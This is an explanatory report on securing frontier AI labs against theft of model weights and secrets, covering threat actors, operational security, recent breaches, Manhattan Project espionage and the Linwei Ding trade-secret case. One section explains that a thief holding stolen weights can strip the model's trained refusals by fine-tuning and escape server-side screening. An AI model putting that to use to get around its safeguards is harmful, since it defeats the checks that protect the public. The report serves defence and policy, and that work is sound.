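# Protecting frontier AI labs from theft by states and criminals: cybersecurity and operational security

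## What these labs hold, who wants it, and the basic terms

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of a lab's valuable assets are information, which a thief can copy without removing anything. Protecting a lab therefore means keeping other people from copying its models, methods and plans. Cybersecurity is the part of this work that defends computers and networks. Operational security, which began in the military, deals with the ordinary facts and habits that reveal secrets.

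### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on licensing AI, points out that a lab keeps the weights in effectively a single computer file, and that obtaining the file is functionally the same as having trained the model.

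A frontier model's weights are expensive to produce but easy to carry. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights of such models take up terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power, though not much per answer. RAND estimated that generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to get than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

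A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model as if he had trained it, but he gains little else. He does not learn how to build the next version, and to serve millions of customers he would still need data centres and engineers to run them. A small group that wants a few copies for hacking could manage with far less. The stolen copy also becomes outdated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. That looks high for now, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone may download. On that estimate, a thief in early 2026 would have gained months. That could still matter a great deal if the stolen model had a dangerous ability that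 the downloadable ones lacked.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make an AI system better, probably keep their value longer than weights. They are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer who learns a better training method can apply it to every model he trains afterwards, but using it also takes thousands of chips, data and skilled staff. Insights therefore appeal mostly to states and companies that already have an AI industry, while weights are useful to almost anyone with the hardware to run them. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that stolen AI secrets become useful sooner than stolen chip designs, because whoever steals a chip design must still build the hardware.

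Code and insights are hard to separate in practice. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The density of the material may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including the weights, elsewhere under strict access controls.

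Stealing much of a lab's training data would gain a rival little. Labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, and a rival can do the same. Data commissioned from experts and customers' conversations are more valuable to steal because a rival can't get them from those sources. A lab's plans, such as release dates, chip orders and what it will accept in a negotiation, lose their value fastest. They are worthless to a hobbyist but valuable to a competitor or to a government about to meet the company's executives.

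### Why nobody can take a stolen model back

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the best guide to what follows a theft. Bengio and colleagues explain that once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw all the copies. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept the file can still run it or upload it elsewhere. Even deletion may not be possible with stolen weights, since a thief may never upload them to a hosting site. The lab also cannot fix flaws in the stolen copy, as it can for every user at once when the model runs on its own servers.

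A thief who steals a model can get around both kinds of safeguard. The first kind runs on the company's servers, which screen requests, keep logs and shut out abusive accounts. A stolen copy runs without those servers. The second kind is part of the model itself, which has been trained to refuse certain requests. The thief can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the harmful behaviour they want. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model in someone else's hands are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

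Developers can make a stolen model harder to misuse by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering may also remove useful abilities, and it remains uncertain how well any such method works against real attackers. A thief can also use a copy of one model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that the lab still operates.

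### Who wants it

Possible thieves range from amateurs to the leading intelligence services, and their motives differ more than their methods. RAND sorts them into five levels by resources and skill.

State intelligence services want military and economic advantage, and they may be as interested in sabotaging AI models as in copying them. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers it very likely that Chinese services are targeting American labs, and he expects Russian services to steal or disrupt if that would help Russia catch up. He draws on an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that China can probably already access model weights and architectures. Arnold cites no documented theft of weights, so these claims are informed suspicion.

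A state-backed company wants a product. In the findings of a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) states that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and it describes state policy and capital behind the spread of Chinese open-weight models. This is a political document that argues for countermeasures. Such extraction also doesn't require a break-in, because a developer can train its model on another model's answers (distillation). For a company that sells or publishes its models, stealing insights may be safer than stealing weights, because a competitor might recognise its own model under a new name, while a stolen training method leaves few traces.

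Commercial rivals in the lab's own country also want to save time and money, but they are subject to the same courts as the lab. They can get much of what they want by hiring the lab's engineers, who aren't allowed to take documents with them but still remember which experiments failed.

Criminal groups want money. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated gang, which took billing data and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into an account. The company suspects that the attackers meant to resell access to language models, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed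 Notion customer chats*, which relays TechCrunch. A criminal can make money from a stolen key immediately, but model weights are harder to sell, although a gang could threaten to publish them or look for a government that would pay.

All these parties can work through an insider, a person with legitimate access who takes or leaks information by choice, for money or under pressure. Axios describes spies who pose as ordinary employees, and employees whose authoritarian home governments pressure them into spying. Ambition can also be a motive. According to his indictment, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began taking files shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. Insiders are valuable because they are already past the many defences meant to keep strangers out. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that it is nearly impossible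 for a company to guard against every insider.

### Cybersecurity and operational security

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission. Its tools include encryption, access controls, monitoring and fixing software flaws. The hardest flaws to defend against are zero-days, which attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Even a company that installs every update on the day it appears is vulnerable to them.

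Operational security, or opsec, starts from the adversary's side. It means finding out which ordinary facts, habits and conversations would help an adversary, and keeping them from it. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War, when commanders suspected that the enemy knew of air raids in advance. A team with the code name Purple Dragon followed missions from planning to landing and looked for whatever an observer could pick up along the way. Much of the warning turned out to come from routine traces, such as the flight notices that planners filed with civil air-traffic controllers, and no one had thought of these as secrets. A presidential directive of 1988 extended the method to other parts of the US government that handle classified or sensitive work. It has five steps, here with a lab in mind:

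1. Identify the critical information. For a lab this might be where an unreleased model runs, or which training method made it better.
2. Analyse the threat: who wants this information, and what can they already see or do?
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities, meaning the places where the information shows, from job advertisements and file names to talk in a restaurant.
4. Assess the risk by weighing how likely an adversary is to exploit each weakness and how much harm would follow.
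5. Apply countermeasures where the risk justifies the cost, then check whether they work.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how outsiders can combine seemingly unimportant facts to gain access. The company had opened Claude Mythos, a new model, only to selected companies for testing, but a group of outsiders also got in, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), a copy of a press article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The group had details of Anthropic's other models from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and one member had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. They used these to make an educated guess at the new model's location online. Details about older models would hardly have looked critical on a list of secrets, but an opsec review would have examined what they implied about the next model and who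 else held related information. Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights.

Some measures belong to both cybersecurity and operational security. Compartmentation gives each person only the information their work requires, so that one spy or one stolen password exposes only a fraction of the company's secrets. Two-party authorisation prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. Exporting a copy of the weights, for instance, would take two employees, and a thief would have to corrupt or deceive both. Both measures hinder research, because people in a research company make progress by reading one another's work and trying things quickly. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, gave much less disruptive advice through Axios. He recommended that a company make an inventory of its proprietary data and find out who has access to them, which amounts to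 a first pass at the opsec process.

### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 someone posted online a Meta model that the company had been sharing with approved researchers, and in early 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak involved someone breaking into the developer's own systems.

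The December 2025 finding needs amending after the Fireworks breaches. Inc. Russia reports that the company's own statement of 9 November 2026 lists model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026) also lists them in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*. Greig mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, adds that the earlier intrusion had reached partly built models. Fireworks mainly runs open models, so the intruders probably reached customers' adapted versions of models whose originals anyone can download. None of these accounts mentions the weights of a frontier lab, so the finding appears to stand for the labs themselves.

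It is weak evidence that they are safe, because copying a file leaves the original in place and victims can be slow to learn what an intruder took. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on 24 October, the day of the second intrusion. When it alerted its customer Notion on 2 November, only synthetic test data were initially thought to be affected. Notion had a confirmed list of the stolen data on 8 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). That attack was noisy, since the intruders ran their own programs on the company's machines. An intelligence service would take more care and would have good reason to keep quiet afterwards, and the victim may also prefer silence.

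Some invented numbers illustrate how little the lack of public reports proves. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a state has copied some lab's weights, and that one such theft in five would become public. Hearing of none should then lower the estimate to about 21%. If four in five became public, the estimate should fall to about 6%. The inference depends almost entirely on how often thefts become public, and nobody outside the intelligence services has a good figure for capable states. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft by clumsy thieves or by leakers who want an audience, since their thefts tend to become known.

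The strength of the defences cannot explain the clean record either. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and note that some developers have made no public security commitments. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper reported the request in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in translation. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

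## The Manhattan Project: strict secrecy and the spies inside it

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented earlier case of a state stealing secrets from a laboratory. Its security officers had powers that no company has, but Soviet intelligence still obtained the bomb's design. Historians can now compare what those officers believed at the time with what had leaked.

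### How the project kept its secrets

The US Army took over the atomic programme in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. Scientists developed the bomb at Los Alamos, a former ranch school on an isolated mesa in New Mexico. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written just after the war, gives two security reasons for choosing the site. Outsiders would find it hard to reach, and staff would have few chances to let something slip to friends and colleagues elsewhere.

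A 9½-foot fence with barbed wire, alarms and 159 floodlights surrounded the technical area, and a second fence surrounded the whole community. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, officials censored private mail from December 1943, monitored some long-distance calls and at first let residents leave the vicinity only in emergencies. People and materials had code names. Plutonium was "94", and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, travelled as James Oberhelm.

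Groves described compartmentation as the heart of security. Under his regulations, employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. The project also practised what people now call operational security. Its buyers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, and Los Alamos received its goods through an office in Los Angeles because an observer could have judged the laboratory's progress from its purchases.

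The secrecy left one trace, a gap in published research. From 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on uranium fission. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on the subject had stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

Staff surveillance was extensive. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that counterintelligence agents posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and that one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. Leading scientists had bodyguards. Boris Pash, an Army investigator, recommended giving Oppenheimer guards who would also keep a check on him.

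Pash had reason to suspect Oppenheimer, who had given money to Communist-supported causes until 1942 and whose wife and brother were former Communists. Groves nevertheless ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July 1943, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves put finishing the bomb quickly ahead of everything else, including vetting staff. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had taken a similar view a year earlier. Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes how the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. Bush overruled the Navy, reasoning that a man who already knew the subject, as Compton did, might be safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

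*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, an article by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports from the project's own declassified history that agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have come from carelessness. In one case, agents traced several sermons about uranium 235 to a Bible college's pamphlet. At Los Alamos, night patrols picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week. The security staff were diligent, but their methods were much better suited to finding careless people than disciplined spies.

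### The dispute over open discussion at Los Alamos

Groves first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. The physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, thought a military environment was unsuited to research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves relented, and in February 1943 he and his scientific adviser, James Conant, promised in writing that the laboratory would start out civilian, which it remained throughout the war.

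Compartmentation was harder to settle. Many of the scientists had seen restrictions on discussion obstruct other military research they had worked on. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the scientists argued that Los Alamos had to do research in a barely explored field, where physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work together on problems nobody could anticipate, so a manager could not decide beforehand who would need which fact. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the plants had produced enough nuclear explosive.

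The military let scientists talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return the scientists accepted stricter isolation from the outside world. Groves also made Oppenheimer responsible for security, which guaranteed that the military would not control what scientists told one another.

In June 1943, Oppenheimer ruled that anyone could see written material if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. He set no rules for conversation but urged people to think before they spoke. He also started a technical colloquium, which soon met weekly. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details at the project's other sites, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

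The freedom to share information within Los Alamos did not extend to the project's other sites. The physicist Edward Condon resigned on 26 April 1943, after about a month at Los Alamos, because he objected to the project's policy of compartmentation. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's early management, explains that he expected the policy to cut Los Alamos off from the sites it had to work with. In June an agreement with the project's Chicago laboratory named the people who could exchange information and the subjects they could cover. The most sensitive matters required a personal visit by Oppenheimer or a designated group leader.

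Participants disagreed about how much compartmentation harmed the project. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He blamed compartmentation for the project's failure to realise that it could produce enough uranium 235 for bombs. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, conceded that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he thought it had wasted talent and time. Groves believed that compartmentation made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs.

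Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics, and his figure is a guess about what would have happened under a different policy. But Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, also worried that the rules for exchange with Chicago were too tight. The policy probably did cause a delay, although nobody has a reliable measure of it.

### What the spies knew and how they passed the vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had the best access of the known spies. He had volunteered to spy for Soviet intelligence in Britain in late 1941 and later came to Los Alamos with the nineteen-member British mission. There he worked in the Theoretical Division on implosion, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. He gave sketches of Fat Man, the implosion bomb, to the courier Harry Gold, according to *Spies*, a page on the laboratory's history. Carnegie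 Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of historian David Holloway's book of that name, adds that he supplied the bomb's components and important dimensions. He also reported the planned date of the first test, and after the war the Soviets knew from him how few bombs the Americans had.

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and passed on data about implosion and other parts of the bomb's design. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* rates his material as less detailed than Fuchs's but important as confirmation. Confirmation would have mattered a lot in Moscow, where the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected that the reports were American disinformation.

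David Greenglass was an Army machinist who also worked on implosion. His wife Ruth carried his information to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence. After Greenglass left the Army in 1946, Soviet intelligence offered to pay for his studies at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him.

There was at least one more spy at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes' account of Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Other spies may never be identified. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and even Soviet intelligence never found out who he was.

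The vetting had several gaps. Fuchs arrived with the British mission and had already worked on Britain's atomic research. The more thorough background checks were typically for people who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control, so Hall and Greenglass, both Americans, were not the usual candidates for them. A ban on everyone with Communist sympathies might have kept the spies out, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer and many other physicists who never spied.

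Surveillance worked better at Berkeley and Chicago, where agents caught several people passing information through local Communists or to Soviet officials. Fuchs and Hall had approached Soviet intelligence themselves, which probably gave investigators fewer contacts to follow. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass didn't know of one another's spying, so catching one would not necessarily have exposed the others.

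The Department of Energy considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented Soviet penetration, given the size of the existing spy network and the number of sympathisers. Even if no one could have kept every spy out, the project might have limited what each one learned. The open discussions at Los Alamos may have helped Fuchs and Hall. But stricter compartmentation would have done little to protect the secret of implosion, because Fuchs and Greenglass needed to know about it for their own work.

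### How Venona exposed them

In 1944, project officials still believed they had prevented any substantial loss of information. They learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, and identifying the spies took years more.

The main breakthrough came from Venona, an American effort to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. The Soviets encrypted the cables with one-time pads, sets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if the sender uses each set only once. But they used some sets twice, which let analysts compare two messages encrypted with the same numbers, cancel the numbers out and begin to work out both texts. US Army codebreakers started in 1943, read the first fragments in 1946 and were recovering many messages by 1948, according to the Department of Energy's *The Venona Intercepts*.

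The decrypted cables referred to the spies by code names, so the FBI had to match the details to real people. Hall was MLAD, Russian for "youngster". One cable gave the real name of ANTENNA's wife, Ethel, which pointed to Julius Rosenberg. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the spy ring began to unravel when the codebreakers found a report Fuchs had written on the bomb project. British authorities questioned him in December 1949, and he confessed within weeks. His confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass.

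Hall admitted nothing under questioning. The government had too little evidence apart from the cables and would not reveal Venona in court, so it never prosecuted him. It kept Venona secret until 1995, although the Soviets had known of it since 1949 from their British agent Kim Philby. Hall acknowledged what he had done only after the decrypted cables became public, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

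### How much time the Soviet Union saved

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program fall between one and three years. The Department of Energy thinks espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and an FAS article cites estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book gives best estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. They tested theirs on 29 August 1949, so espionage would have saved them roughly one and a half to three years.

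There is good evidence that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme a lot of work. The first Soviet bomb had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in July 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had let his scientists skip many laborious phases of the work.

One argument for a smaller saving is that Soviet physics was already strong. By 1941 Soviet scientists had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Holloway also credits them with developing the hydrogen bomb independently, although this is weaker evidence because, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Fuchs passed on information about it. The Soviets also wasted some of what they stole because Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research,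 and they repeated the work themselves. Stalin started a full-scale programme only after Hiroshima, when the Americans had already shown that a bomb would work.

The spies saved the Soviets a great deal of time if the bomb's design was holding them up, but much less if the bottleneck was uranium. The Soviets had to obtain uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and search for deposits at home, according to The New York Review of Books.

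Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 American estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in about 1951, while Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The 1951 forecast fits Holloway's dates, but this is only a rough check because a forecast can be wrong for many reasons besides espionage.

### What carries over to a commercial lab

Most of the atomic spies acted out of ideology rather than for money, so higher pay would not have stopped them. Some may have wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb, and an AI researcher could similarly want to prevent a single company or country from controlling the most capable models.

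A lab should also expect to learn of a theft late. The Soviets had tested their bomb before anyone questioned Fuchs. The crucial evidence came from intercepted Soviet communications, and a company has no lawful way to intercept such messages. The lab would depend on a government to warn it, and that government might stay silent to protect its source, as the United States did in Hall's case.

Compartmentation would also slow a commercial lab's research, because its staff have the same difficulty predicting which facts they will need. If Szilard's figure was anywhere near right, secrecy delayed the Americans by about as much time as espionage saved the Soviets. The policy was still defensible, since its main purpose was to keep the bomb from Germany, and no German spy is known to have penetrated the project.

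AI companies lack the project's wartime powers. A company can monitor its own systems, but it cannot censor its employees' private mail or confine them to an isolated site. The Army could also control where a suspect went next. When it called up one man whom the Chicago laboratory had dismissed, officials found secret papers in his baggage and had him posted to the Pacific. If an AI company dismisses a suspected spy, he may join a competitor, whereas the Manhattan Project was the only employer in the country building atomic bombs.

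The largest difference between the atomic case and the theft of model weights is what the thief obtains. To build a bomb from the stolen design, the Soviet Union still needed four years, uranium and a workforce that the CIA put at up to 460,000 people, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. The atomic case is therefore a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights, which also take skilled people and industry to use.

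## Linwei Ding and the files taken from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, secretly copied more than a thousand confidential files from the company's network in 2022 and 2023 while he was working with start-ups in China. He seems to have acted out of ambition, unlike most of the atomic spies. The trade secrets in the case described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models, but did not include model weights.

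### What Ding could see and what he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that made GPUs, the chips on which many AI companies train their models, work efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job authorised him to access confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that runs it and the AI models it supports. Google buys its GPUs from another company but designs its own alternative, the TPU. It links thousands of TPUs into a single supercomputer, using custom machines, network cards and several layers of software.

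Ding copied material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

Published figures for what Ding took vary, partly because they count different things. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft Of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*, and raised this to more than 1,000 in 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors claimed 105 documents were trade secrets. The more than two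 thousand pages cited in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential* are probably those 105 documents.

### The second career

On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after Ding's first upload, the head of a young Chinese company called Rongshu emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. This is the first job email in the indictment, although Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the company as already courting him when he began copying files. Rongshu wanted to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to his work at Google.

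Ding spent almost five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build a system that manages large clusters of AI chips, as Google's software does. On 24 November he pitched the company at a Beijing conference held by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. A few days later he circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The US Department of Justice alleged that he did not tell Google about either company.

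### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding over a later upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China again, he sent more files to a second personal account, and by 8 December a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States so that Ding would appear to be at the office.

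On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. Google learned of his conference pitch only around 29 December. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage revealed the badge scans. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

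### Two offences and fourteen counts

American law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because it is secret. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant took the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing and intending that this would injure the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities or agents. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of economic espionage.

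Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for each. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all fourteen counts. Judge Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August.

| What the documents described | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
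|---|---|---|
| Internal specifications of the TPU chip's main components | Count 1: guilty | Count 8: guilty, then overturned |
| Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Count 2: guilty | Count 9: guilty, then overturned |
| Software that manages TPUs and divides work among them | Count 3: guilty | Count 10: guilty, then overturned |
| Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Count 4: guilty | Count 11: guilty, then overturned |
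| Software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them | Count 5: guilty | Count 12: guilty, then overturned |
| A chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines | Count 6: guilty | Count 13: guilty, then overturned |
| Networking software for the SmartNIC | Count 7: guilty | Count 14: guilty, then overturned |

The evidence of theft included Ding's uploads, his efforts to hide what he was doing, and his statements to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors argued that the documents let him skip large parts of the design process.

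Ding's lawyers mainly disputed that the documents were trade secrets. Lora Krsulich told the jury that Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology and that the company had marked even a cartoon "Confidential", as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. She compared the information to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions that Google had spent on infrastructure. Her colleague Grant Fondo said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Fondo also argued that "Google chose openness over security", according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026), and the defence pointed out that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents.

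Prosecutors said Google had restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Both claims could be true, because the defence's figure applied to many of the documents Ding copied, but not necessarily to the 105. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets. They could therefore have accepted the defence's argument for some documents and rejected it for others. The argument failed here, but it gives companies a legal reason to limit access, since a lab that lets everyone read a document may later struggle to prove that it was a secret.

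The evidence for economic espionage was weaker and dated from late 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies encouraging AI development. In December, he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month listed Chinese government agencies and universities as intended customers.

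By then the uploads had been over for months. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never argued to the jury that the download was theft. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

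That reasoning is persuasive on the evidence reported, because someone could steal files to advance his career and only later think of a government as a customer. The ruling establishes only that prosecutors had not proved what Ding knew or intended when he took the files. The Chinese state may still have been interested in them.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low given how serious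 the theft was.

Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile, though the copying was certainly persistent. In his August ruling, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). At sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

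The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The law it used targets those who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so it did not need to prove espionage. China's commerce ministry objected that the sanctions severely harmed Chinese businesses. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. However, the indictment describes an agreement that gave a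 MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

### Which controls might have stopped him

Google had some version of most of the controls that might have stopped Ding. The main account of them is the indictment, where the US Department of Justice had reason to describe them favourably because it had to show that Google took reasonable measures.

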